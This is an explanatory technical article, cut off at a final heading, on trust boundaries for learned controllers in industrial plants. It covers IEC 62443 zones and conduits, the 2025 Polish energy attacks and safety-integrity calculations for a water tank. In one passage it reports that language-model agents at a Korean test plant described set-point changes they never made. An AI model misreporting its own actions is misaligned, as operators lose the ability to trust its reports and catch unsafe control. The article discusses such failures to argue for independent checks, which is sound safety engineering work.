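# Trust boundaries and component isolation for learned controllers in critical infrastructure

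## What is a learned controller, and what has to be protected from it?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that measure and drive physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. It runs power stations, waterworks, gas pipelines and chemical plants. For most of its history, engineers wrote the rules that turn measurements into commands. A learned controller instead learns how to do this from data, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those with better results. Nobody can fully predict from inspecting such a controller how it will act in a situation that its training did not contain. A plant owner who installs one therefore has to decide how much of the plant it may reach, and what must keep working when it goes wrong.

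### Control loops, levels and safety systems

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the value the operators want, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The process changes, and the sensor measures again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so that one loop determines the set point of another.

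Many loops run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that the plant's engineers program. The program may contain simple logic and timers, or the standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, which corrects a deviation according to its size, accumulated history and rate of change. Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers data from scattered sites such as pumping stations and sends commands back, while a distributed control system does similar work within one refinery or power station. Operators watch the process and change set points through screens called the human-machine interface.

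Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which O'Reilly's *Architecture and Communication in an Industrial Control System* traces to a 1994 work by Williams. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners from six other countries.

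| Level | Equipment | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
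| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for workflow and data analysis |

CISA finds predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. These levels describe functions, and Tripwire's *Revisiting the Relevance of the Industrial DMZ (iDMZ)* notes that the Purdue model, which defines them, was not originally a security architecture. Security practitioners have since built on it. For example, OT Security Notes' *Purdue Model* (2026) places a buffer network at "Level 3.5" and forbids any direct connection from the business levels to the levels below the buffer.

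A second division, between ordinary control and safety, cuts across the levels. The ordinary control system, which the standards call the basic process control system, runs continuously to keep the process at its set points. The safety system, or safety instrumented system, acts only when a measurement passes a fixed threshold, and brings the process to a safe state. It typically has sensors, a logic solver that makes the decision, and final elements such as shut-off valves. Designers often keep the two systems independent so that a failure of ordinary control cannot impair the safety system. According to NIST, safety systems were historically entirely separate, but some modern products let the two systems communicate or combine them in a single device. Learned controllers belong in the ordinary control system. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions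 in OT.

### A tank that must not overflow

For example, a water tank with a floor area of 10 square metres overflows when the level reaches 4.0 m. A learned controller reads the level and sets the opening of an inlet valve, which passes at most 0.05 cubic metres a second. Water leaves through an outlet at a rate the controller does not set. The controller's task is to keep the level below 3.8 m. If the level still reaches 3.9 m, a trip, which is one action of the safety system, closes a second valve on the inlet line. The trip accepts no commands from the learned controller.

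The sensors and both valves belong to Level 0, and the learned controller works at Level 1. The trip is the first thing that has to be protected from the controller. If the controller fails completely, the tank will still not overflow as long as the second valve closes in time and whatever disabled the controller has not also disabled the trip. Functional-safety standards separately grade trips by how often they may fail.

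### Four roles

How much harm a learned controller can do depends largely on what its output can reach.

A learned controller in its most limited role only advises. It reads plant data and recommends an action, such as an early pump overhaul, and a person decides. CISA suggests feeding such recommendations into the plant's existing change-management process. The person is then the only check on the model, and a weaker one than it seems. The same guidance warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and that a model may produce false but plausible information.

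A controller in the second role changes set points. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls this set-point scheduling and places it above the regulatory layer, where it pursues economic goals as prices and consumption change. At the tank, the learned controller would send a level set point of, say, 3.0 m to a conventional PID loop, which would operate the valve and can keep that set point within fixed limits.

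In the third role, the learned controller drives the actuator directly, as at the tank, with no conventional loop between its output and the valve. PID controllers still dominate this layer, and many of the designs that Bloor and colleagues survey add to a PID controller instead of replacing it, for example by learning to tune it. CISA urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

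The fourth role belongs to language-model agents that use engineering tools and can write new programs for the PLC. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built such an agent for a small sorting machine and gave it four levels of access: it can answer questions, write code, have the code compiled, and deploy it to the PLC. An engineer must start the compilation and confirm the deployment. At the first level the agent only advises, but at the fourth it can replace the logic that contains the plant's ordinary limits, which neither a set point nor a valve command can do. Successful compilation is also only weak evidence that such code works safely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, ran programs written by language models in simulated plants, across 100 synthetic tasks, and found that programs that had passed a common check of format and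 inputs and outputs could still fail the task or violate safety.

A learned component's role depends on its connections, not on the type of model. A language model that can write only one number, within limits, has the second role. Plants already use learned components in several of these roles.

### What the weights leave open

In reinforcement learning, a controller is a policy π that maps the state *x* of the plant to a control *u*. For the tank, *x* might contain the level and the outlet flow, and *u* is the valve opening. Training adjusts π to minimise the expected sum of penalties over time. The engineer chooses the penalties, perhaps a small one for straying from the target and a large one for exceeding 3.8 m. The expected sum is an average over possible runs, and Bloor and colleagues note that the standard form of training with constraints also keeps violations low only on average.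 A single run can still violate a constraint, and they consider this level of protection insufficient for most engineering systems.

The policy is usually a neural network, made of layers of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has the weights can compute the exact command for any one state, but can't see the controller's overall behaviour by reading them. In a PLC program, an engineer can read the line that closes the valve above 3.8 m, and its effect is the same whatever the outlet flow. In the network, the same behaviour, if it exists, is spread over all the weights. Many networks amount to a patchwork of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of states, and *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) cites examples in which the number of regions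 grows exponentially with the number of units. Proof by computer is also difficult. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) reports that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow.

If a learned controller runs a tank with two measurements, an engineer can check it by sweeping the whole range of inputs in small steps. But Bloor and colleagues estimate that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, which is too many to sweep.

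Testing on recorded data does not establish which rule a controller has learned, because several rules can fit the same record. Suppose that, over years of operation, the tank was nearly full only when the outlet flow was low. "Close the valve when the level is high" and "close the valve when the outlet flow is low" then fit the data equally well. The two rules give different commands when the tank is nearly full and the outlet flow is normal, but the record contains no such state. Training from a fixed record can make the problem worse. The algorithm has to estimate how well actions that nobody took would have worked, and it tends to pick those whose results it has overestimated.

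Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, produced this situation on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also correctly nested, so checking the counts and checking the nesting gave the same answer. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new data of the same kind. When tested on strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, some networks accepted them and others rejected them. A small group judged by the first symbol alone, a rule they did not apply to familiar data. Network depth, training settings and the random starting point all influenced the outcome.

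The same experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because the team could usually predict which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar strings by looking at where it directed its attention on familiar ones. But the tasks were simple and synthetic, and the predictions relied on correlations across a large population of networks trained for the same task. A plant owner has only one controller and no such population to compare it with. The correlations could also mislead. When the team removed some of the internal patterns associated with a rule, they found that those patterns had been working against it.

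Research on the internal workings of neural networks has not yet filled this gap. In their survey of that research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers still build powerful systems without fully understanding how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. They list incompleteness, scalability and transfer to networks other than transformers among the open problems. The last of these matters for process control, where many networks are not transformers. CISA recommends that operators explore explainability tools but calls it an open question whether these would be adequate for OT.

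### The boundary and the failures it must stop

If inspection cannot show that the controller is trustworthy, the surrounding system has to provide the protection. A trust boundary is a line where the receiving side checks incoming data and commands before anything relies on them. Isolation means that problems on one side cannot bypass this check and reach the other through shared memory, a forgotten network link or a common password. In the industrial security standard IEC 62443, boundaries of this kind surround groups of equipment called zones, which are connected by defined paths called conduits.

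*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a working example at a real air-handling test plant in Korea, where language-model agents changed set points. Every command had to pass through one piece of code that the agents could not alter. This code checked whether the run allowed that set point, whether the value was in the permitted range, and whether a person had recently written to the plant. It also checked the change against limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time between changes. It wrote the value only if every check passed, then read it back and recorded it.

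Their live runs also show mistaken controllers, whose software is intact and whose data are sound but whose commands are wrong. Over 14 runs the agents sent 61 commands to the checking layer, which refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a set point that the run did not allow, and nine exceeded the cumulative limit. The refusal count needs careful reading because nobody had told the agents which set point they could change, and they learned it from the refusals. Their false reports are harder to excuse. In at least four runs the agents reported changes that they had not made, and in one they issued no command for over three hours while describing five changes. Yet 12 of the 14 runs reached their target, so competent results are weak evidence that a controller needs no checking. At the tank, a mistaken controller leaves the inlet open as the level passes 3.8 m, and the trip protects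 against this error.

A controller fed false data is a different case, because it may be doing exactly what it was trained to do. If the level sensor sticks at 2 m, opening the valve is correct for that reading but wrong for the tank's actual level. A check on the command alone will let it through, since an open valve is normal at 2 m. This can happen without an attacker. Joo and Kim list an incident at the Korean plant in which a humidity reading held at 0 per cent set off a cascade of stops, and the plant's operators already distrust those sensors in very dry air. An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately by altering the readings or, earlier, the training data. The trip helps against this failure only if it has its own level sensor.

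An attacker may also take over the controller. Unlike a controller that is merely mistaken, an attacker can pick the worst moment, hold the valve fully open and send the operators a reassuring level reading at the same time. The attacker can also use the controller's network connections to reach other equipment. NIST's list of incidents that an OT owner should expect includes unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds, false information sent to operators, and interference with the safety system itself. A separate sensor doesn't help if the trip's logic accepts new programs over a network that the controller can reach, because the attacker can remove the trip before opening the valve. NIST's guide recommends keeping the physical key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except while somebody is programming them.

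## How does industrial security divide a plant into zones and conduits?

Zones and conduits are the usual way to keep an attacker or a faulty program from moving between machines in a plant. They come from IEC 62443, a series of security standards that the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop together. The series began in the process industries. Building automation, medical devices and transport have since adopted it, according to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance.

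All the equipment in a zone has the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels that share their own requirements. A channel is a single link, such as the one over which an operator's screen reads values from a PLC. The distinction between conduit and channel matters in practice. In December 2025, an attacker stopped a turbine in Poland with the help of a channel that nobody had written requirements for.

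### From an inventory to an approved design

Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), sets out how an owner divides a plant into zones and conduits. ISA (2020) warns in the parallel American edition that there is no simple recipe, because plants face different threats and owners tolerate different amounts of risk. The standard therefore prescribes seven steps in a fixed order and leaves most of the judgements to the owner.

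The owner first identifies the system under consideration, including its components, its perimeter and every point of access from outside. At the tank, this covers the PLC, the operators' screen, the trip, the computer that runs the learned controller, and any cellular modem through which a supplier reads diagnostics. An access point that the owner overlooks here will probably be missing from every later step.

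The owner then carries out an initial risk assessment, drawing on the plant's existing hazard studies. The tank's hazard study already includes the overflow, so the owner now assesses whether somebody could cause it through the network.

In the third step, the owner partitions the system into zones and conduits. ISA lists five separations to consider. The first two separate business equipment from control equipment and safety equipment from the rest. The other three set apart devices that connect only temporarily, wireless devices, and devices that connect over external networks. At the tank, the trip and the laptop that an engineer plugs in twice a year each get their own zone.

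The owner then compares the initial risk with the risk it is willing to tolerate. If the initial risk is low enough, the owner can go straight to the documentation. Otherwise each zone and conduit needs a detailed assessment, which is the fifth and longest step. For each one, the owner identifies threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, estimates how likely an attack would be without any protection, and sets a target security level. The owner then takes into account the protections already in place, works out the remaining risk, and adds further measures if it is still too high. Setting the target first keeps existing protections, such as an old firewall, from lowering it.

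ISAGCA notes that the standard does not prescribe a method for any of these estimates. An annex includes sample matrices that combine likelihood with severity, but the owner chooses the scale. Two competent teams could therefore assign different levels to the same tank.

The sixth step produces the cybersecurity requirements specification. It contains the drawings and characteristics of the zones and conduits, the threats the owner considered, the tolerable risk, and the assumptions about the operating environment. In the last step, the owner approves the result, because the owner is accountable for running the plant and will bear any remaining risk.

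### What the security levels grade

The series sorts its technical requirements under seven headings, which it calls foundational requirements. The right-hand column applies them to the tank.

| Foundational requirement | Example at the tank |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | The PLC accepts valve commands only from the learned controller's computer |
| Use control | That computer can request a valve opening but cannot reprogram the PLC |
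| System integrity | Nobody can alter the trained weights or the trip's logic unnoticed |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the process data |
| Restricted data flow | No path leads from the office to the trip |
| Timely response to events | Staff receive and follow up reports of repeated failed logins |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic does not stop the PLC |

Security levels run from 1 to 4 and describe the kind of attacker a zone or conduit must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or coincidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and generic skills. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same knowledge but extended resources and high motivation. Safety integrity levels also run from 1 to 4, but they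 grade how reliable a safety function must be and can't be converted to or from security levels.

IEC explains that the security level of a zone or conduit is more precisely a vector of seven values, one for each foundational requirement, and that a single number is a simplification. The conduit that carries the learned controller's valve commands might have the vector (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2), in the order of the table above. Confidentiality gets only a 1 because the valve opening is not very sensitive information. Availability can stay at 2 if the PLC closes the inlet whenever the commands stop arriving.

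The standards also distinguish three uses of the scale. The target level is the protection that the risk assessment calls for. The capability level is the protection a product can provide without extra measures when properly integrated and configured. The achieved level is the protection the plant has in operation. Suppose the target for the command conduit is 3 and the tank's old PLC can authenticate senders only to level 2. The owner can replace the PLC or add a compensating countermeasure, such as a device in front of it that authenticates the sender. IEC points out that compensating countermeasures matter most for existing plants, whose equipment may stay in use for many years.

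The four security levels describe only attackers and do not measure whether a component's commands are good. ISAGCA's general definition is wider, and treats a security level as confidence that a zone is free from vulnerabilities and "functions in the intended manner". An owner could protect the learned controller's computer to level 4, confirm that the weights are exactly those the developers delivered, and still have a controller that opens the valve at the wrong moment.

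### Zones and conduits at the tank

The tank plant divides into five permanent zones:

- The office zone holds business computers, including the one on which analysts train new versions of the controller.
- The supervisory zone holds the operators' screen and the data archive.
- The control zone holds the PLC, the level sensor, the outlet flow meter and the inlet valve.
- The learned-controller zone holds one computer, which runs the trained network.
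- The safety zone holds the trip's own level sensor, its logic solver and the second inlet valve.

An owner might set a target of 2 for the office and supervisory zones and 3 for the other three. The maintenance laptop forms a sixth, temporary zone, also with a target of 3. The table below lists every conduit with an illustrative level, which is the highest value in that conduit's vector.

| Direction | Permitted messages | Target level |
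|---|---|---|
| Control → learned controller | Level, outlet flow and actual valve position, once a second | 3 |
| Learned controller → control | One number, the requested inlet opening from 0 to 100 per cent | 3 |
| Control → supervisory | Measurements, valve position, alarms | 2 |
| Supervisory → control | Choice of manual or automatic operation; valve opening when in manual | 3 |
| Safety → supervisory | Trip status and the reading of the trip's own sensor | 3 |
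| Supervisory → office | Copy of the data archive | 2 |
| Laptop → control | New PLC programs, on site only | 3 |
| Laptop → learned controller | New weights, on site only | 3 |
| Laptop → safety | New trip logic, on site only, with the key switch turned | 3 |

Readings and commands have separate conduits because a false command can do more direct harm than a leaked reading. No conduit joins the learned controller to the trip, and none leads from the office into the plant. The PLC handles the switch to manual, so operators can regain control of the valve even if the learned controller's computer stops responding.

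Because the learned controller is in a separate zone, the PLC needs a way to run the tank, or at least to stop it safely, without the controller's commands. IEC 62443 classes the control function, the safety functions and the operator's ability to see and handle the process as essential functions. According to ISAGCA, these must continue even if the protection at a zone boundary closes and cuts the zone off. If the boundary around the control zone closes, the learned controller's commands no longer reach the PLC. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, similarly advises that each zone should be able to sustain its critical functions with little reliance on outside networks.

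### Firewalls, buffer networks and diodes

A firewall compares each message with a list of rules and drops whatever the rules do not allow. A firewall between the learned controller and the PLC would admit only traffic from the controller's address to the PLC's address in one industrial protocol. This stops a hijacked controller from searching the network for other machines or logging in to them, but a harmful message can still get through if the rules allow it. Anyone who controls the firewall's administrator account can also rewrite the rules.

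A demilitarised zone is the buffer network at "Level 3.5" of the Purdue model, usually with a firewall on each side. The supervisory zone sends a copy of its archive to a server in the buffer, where office staff can read it. To reach the supervisory zone, malware in the office would have to take over the buffer server and then get through the second firewall. For remote maintenance, CISA recommends jump hosts, which are tightly controlled computers that an engineer must log in to before reaching anything else. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* lists multi-factor login alongside jump hosts.

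Security also depends on which side opens the connection. CISA describes traffic in OT as mainly one-way, with plant systems pushing data out and few connections coming in. If the archive opens the connection to send its data, the firewall can refuse every connection that starts outside. However, most network protocols return replies over the same connection, so an attacker who controls the receiving server could hide something harmful in a reply.

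A data diode removes the return path as well. It enforces one direction in hardware, for example with a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other. A wrong setting or a stolen password cannot make it carry data backwards. But the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. At the tank, diodes suit the trip's status messages and the archive copy, since neither needs a reply.

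A diode fully protects a plant from a learned component only if the component just gives advice. Suppose the owner rents the tank's controller as a service that runs in a supplier's data centre. Measurements can leave through the diode, but valve commands cannot return through it, so the owner must open a second path inwards. If that path is a firewall rule, an attacker at the supplier can send commands that match the rule. If it is a second diode that points inwards, the hardware enforces the direction of the commands but does not check their content. The two diodes together form a two-way link, and the plant is as exposed to a bad valve command as it would be without them.

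Running the controller on site still leaves a path into the plant. The analysts train new weights in the office, using data that left the plant, and an engineer carries them back on the laptop. CISA treats removable media as a significant route for attackers into isolated plants and advises operators to verify cryptographic signatures on whatever comes in. A valid signature on the weights shows who released them and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the neural network will act when the tank is nearly full.

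### Boundaries that failed in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, an attacker struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident-response teams, describes the attacks as purely destructive.

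The farms' networks often had separate segments, like the zones in a zone drawing. But at each site, one device was both the firewall and the remote access gateway. It was open to the internet and accepted logins without a second factor. The attacker obtained administrator rights on it and probably used them to get an account with access to every segment. CERT Polska adds that, without such an account, the attacker could have reconfigured the device to the same effect. The segmentation therefore only obstructed people who did not control the firewall.

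Many devices behind the firewall still had their factory passwords. Some controllers could verify the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had switched that feature on, and a known flaw might have let the attacker bypass it anyway. In IEC 62443 terms, the achieved security level was well below the capability security level. The grid operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating power, although CERT Polska believes the attacker had enough access to disrupt generation.

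At the large heat and power plant, the attacker passed through jump hosts. Some gateway accounts lacked a second factor, and the gateway had stored some users' login details for the jump host, so the attacker needed no further password. After months inside the network, the attacker tried to wipe the plant's computers, but detection software on those computers, well inside the perimeter, blocked the attempt.

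A second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, fared worse in the same campaign. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed the attack in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attacker's route through a private mobile data network, managed by a grid operator, that linked equipment at a wind farm and at the plant. The grid operator required the farm to communicate over a serial link in one industrial protocol, and the farm complied. But nobody had set requirements for the administrative interface of the farm's cellular router, which sat on a network segment behind the firewall that the attacker already controlled.

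The attacker used that router to enter the private network, which was configured to let any device contact any other. One of those devices, a controller at the heat and power plant, still had its factory password and could reach both the supervisory system and the equipment that ran the plant. The attacker also tried and failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, but by then this made little difference. On 29 December the attacker stopped several PLCs and locked them with passwords, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators at first thought a contractor had caused the stoppage by mistake. They restored the PLCs from backups quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

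The serial link was a sound conduit with a narrow list of permitted messages, and the attacker did not need to break it. The attacker went through a channel that the requirements did not mention and a network that both sites trusted because it was private. CERT Polska now recommends that plants treat such networks as untrusted. A plant that cannot verify the security of such a network should trust it no more than the internet. CERT Polska surveyed several organisations that use these networks and found that the same open configuration is common in Poland.

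### Zero trust inside the boundary

Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an attacker is already inside the network. A machine gets no privileges because of its location in the network, and each access request is checked for identity, context and risk. CISA's April 2026 guide adapts the approach to OT and describes applying office methods wholesale as neither reasonable nor feasible. Many old devices cannot check identities, and an ordinary network scan can knock some of them offline. A strict login can also create a hazard if it locks out an operator in an emergency, so the guide calls for documented emergency access.

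Much of the guide restates established practice, including the separation of control from safety systems, but it demands more of owners after they have drawn the zones. CISA warns that segmentation alone is not foolproof, since people bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive rules. Owners should therefore treat segmentation as a policy to enforce and keep validating. Changes to the access rules should go through the plant's formal change process, with a safety review. CISA also tells owners to keep the office and plant login systems completely separate. Shared privileged accounts can quickly undo a partition. At the large Polish plant, they let the attacker move freely across the organisation's systems.

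The most useful addition for a learned controller is access control on individual data points. PLCs store each measurement and command under a name or address, often called a tag, and the guide suggests specific read and write permissions for each tag. At the tank, the learned controller could read three tags (level, outlet flow and valve position) and write one, the requested opening. A rule that allows all traffic in the PLC's protocol might also let the controller overwrite an alarm threshold.

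The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed with its own information sheet on 8 October 2026, aimed mainly at owners of national security and defence systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the sheet calls for continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications, and that the announcement set no deadline. The sheet also addresses AI in OT, the subject of earlier CISA guidance that the agency had joined (NSA, 2025). According to ExecutiveGov, the agency says that AI inside OT creates new attack surfaces and warns that attackers use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster.

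Verifying workflows could go further than verifying identities if it included a check that a command makes sense at that moment. The press accounts do not describe such a check. An identity check will pass the learned controller's computer every time, because its identity is genuine.

### Do zones contain embedded AI?

Suppliers now build AI into supervisory and distributed control systems, and some security practitioners think the existing standards already deal with it. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says a company that follows ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits permit only the communication that the owner has explicitly allowed, so the boundary blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the owner has allowed it.

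Reynolds's argument is right for connections that are not on the list. Suppose a software update makes the tank's learned controller send process data to its supplier. The table of conduits contains no such path, so the firewall drops the traffic, and the owner doesn't need to know anything about the weights. The firewall would also drop the traffic if an attacker took over the controller and looked for the trip. The argument is strongest for data leaks and missing access controls, the main subjects of the article that quotes Reynolds. The article cites an IBM study in which 97 per cent of the organisations that reported AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI, although those breaches occurred in business systems, not OT.

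The Polish attack does not refute him either, because sites with factory passwords and an administrative interface outside the requirements were hardly following the standard. It does show how much his condition matters, since a drawing with the right zones would have looked much the same before the attack whether or not the sites met it.

The claim fails when a harmful command is of a permitted type and travels over a permitted conduit. Suppose the level is 3.5 m, the outlet is shut, and the learned controller requests an inlet opening of 100 per cent. The message passes every rule in the table because it comes from the right computer, goes to the right tag and contains a number in the permitted range. The level then rises by 5 mm a second and reaches the trip's threshold of 3.9 m after 80 seconds. This requires no connection outside the list, and the cause could be an attacker, a false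 level reading or a mistake that the controller learned in training.

A good risk assessment under the standard might have found this case. In the fifth step, the owner identifies threats and consequences, which are not limited to forbidden connections. The owner may also add any countermeasure, including a check on the content of each command. But the fifth step also requires an estimate of how likely the event is. For an attack, the owner can at least reason from the attacker's means and motivation. The security levels don't cover mistakes in a controller's learned weights, and the standard provides no method for estimating how likely those mistakes are.

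Others in the same article are more cautious than Reynolds. Mike Carr, field chief technology officer of the security company Xona Systems, advises companies to isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and to have a person approve any change the AI recommends for critical infrastructure. Following this advice would close the gap by removing the command conduit, but it would also rule out the tank's learned controller, which sends a new valve opening every second, too often for a person to approve each one.

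## Why are safety functions kept separate from ordinary control?

A harmful valve command can pass every firewall rule, so the owner needs to know how reliable the trip is. IEC 61508 describes how to assess this for electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants.

### From a hazard to a required reliability

The owner estimates how often a hazard, here an overflow, would happen without protection, and decides how often it can tolerate one. IEC (2003), in its guidance on applying IEC 61511, notes that such targets may be specific to a site or company. Suppose control failures would overfill the tank once every 10 years without protection, and the owner tolerates one overflow every 10,000 years. The protections must then reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000.

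The owner divides this factor among several layers of protection. In Kenexis's functional safety podcast, Ed Marszal, an engineer on the ISA committee for these systems, describes the standard's picture of the layers as an onion. The process is at the centre, and ordinary control surrounds it. The next layers, which include relief valves, alarms that operators act on, and the safety system, prevent an accident. The layers outside those only limit the damage, and the emergency services come after them. A basin around the tank would be one of the layers that limit damage, since it catches the water after the overflow.

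The measure of a trip's reliability is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it does not work when needed. A demand is an occasion when the trip is needed. The standards sort PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table below gives the range for each level, as listed by the instrument maker PR electronics, and its right-hand column is the inverse of the PFD.

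| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | Over 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | Over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The tank's trip has a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 range. This figure covers the whole chain of level sensor, logic solver and second inlet valve. According to the IEC, a single component has no SIL apart from its use in a specific function. A logic solver suitable for SIL 3 therefore still leaves the trip at SIL 2 if the valve sticks too often.

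The PFD also depends on testing, because a trip that rarely acts can break without anyone noticing. Suppose hidden faults disable the tank's trip once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. Each fault then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the trip is out of action for about half a year in every 100 years, which gives the PFD of 0.005. Testing only every two years would double the PFD.

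This arithmetic covers random failures, such as a worn valve, but not mistakes in the trip's design, which cause a failure every time the same conditions recur. If an engineer enters the threshold as 4.9 m instead of 3.9 m, the trip will fail on every demand, whatever its calculated PFD. The UK's safety regulator, HSE, therefore lists separate defences against such systematic failures, including controlling the design and modification process and using different technologies for different protections.

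### How much credit can ordinary control earn?

The ordinary control system can also protect the tank. For example, the PLC could close the inlet valve at 3.85 m regardless of the learned controller's output. But clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511, as Marszal reads it out, lets an owner claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10 for such a layer. The limit exists because nobody has to build the ordinary control system to the safety standard. Even to claim a factor of 10, he says, the owner must document the function and test it regularly.

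A similar limit applies to how rarely the owner may assume that ordinary control fails. According to IEC, the owner cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 an hour, or about 0.09 a year, unless the system meets the standard. The tank's rate of 0.1 a year is already close to that limit.

Clause 9.3.4 limits how often one scenario may rely on the ordinary control system. The owner may count two protections that run through that system, or only one if the system itself causes the problem. Marszal says his fault-tree calculations, which trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident, support this rule. Two protections that share only the control system's processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor keeps them from reaching 1,000.

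He illustrates the rules with a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The safety system can put out the flame, but restarting takes a long time, so some plants delay the shutdown and first let the control system turn the flame down to a minimum. If a pump fails, the owner may count both this flame reduction and an alarm for hot tubes. If the flow control loop fails, the owner may count only one of them, and the flame reduction will probably not qualify because it uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

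### The calculation for the tank

Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the frequency of the initial failure by the chance that each layer fails. IEC (2016) places the method in an informative annex of IEC 61511, so plants may use other methods.

At the tank, an alarm with its own level sensor sounds at 3.5 m and signals the operator to stop the supply pump. The pump switch works even if the inlet valve is stuck. HSE gives 1 in 10 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly, and treats 1 in 100 as the best that exceptional care can achieve. The alarm appears on the operators' screen, which is part of the ordinary control system, so it counts as the one further protection that clause 9.3.4 allows. The PLC's cut-off at 3.85 m is still worth having but adds no credit.

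| Step | Alarm has its own sensor | Alarm shares the controller's sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Control failures that would overfill the tank | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Chance that the alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Chance that the trip fails | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Overflows | 0.00005 a year | 0.0005 a year |
| Target | 0.0001 a year | 0.0001 a year |

To meet its safety target, the tank must overflow no more than once in 10,000 years. It overflows once in 20,000 years if the alarm has its own sensor, but once in 2,000 years if the alarm and the controller share one. If the shared sensor sticks at 2 m, the controller keeps filling the tank and the alarm stays silent. IEC therefore counts an alarm as protection only if its sensor does not also serve a control loop whose failure would make the alarm necessary.

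This rule may seem harsh, since a stuck valve or a bad command from the learned controller would leave the shared sensor working. Let *s* be the share of control failures that begin in the sensor. The alarm is useless in those cases and fails 1 time in 10 in the others, so the number of overflows a year is

0.1 × [*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)] × 0.005.

If the sensor causes a quarter of the failures, the result is about 0.00016, which still misses the target. To meet it, the owner would have to show that the sensor causes no more than one failure in nine. Adding another sensor is probably easier to justify than that claim. The alarm cannot use the trip's sensor, because IEC also rules out an alarm sensor that is part of the safety system. The owner's other option is to improve the trip until its PFD is 0.001, the lowest value in the SIL 2 range.

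Even the better result depends on the operator having enough time. With the inlet fully open, the operator has 80 seconds between the alarm and the trip if the outlet is shut, and 400 seconds if 0.04 cubic metres a second are leaving through it. IEC requires a documented response, training and sufficient time before an owner counts an alarm as protection. A failure rate of 1 in 10 may be optimistic when the operator has only 80 seconds.

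### Common-cause failure

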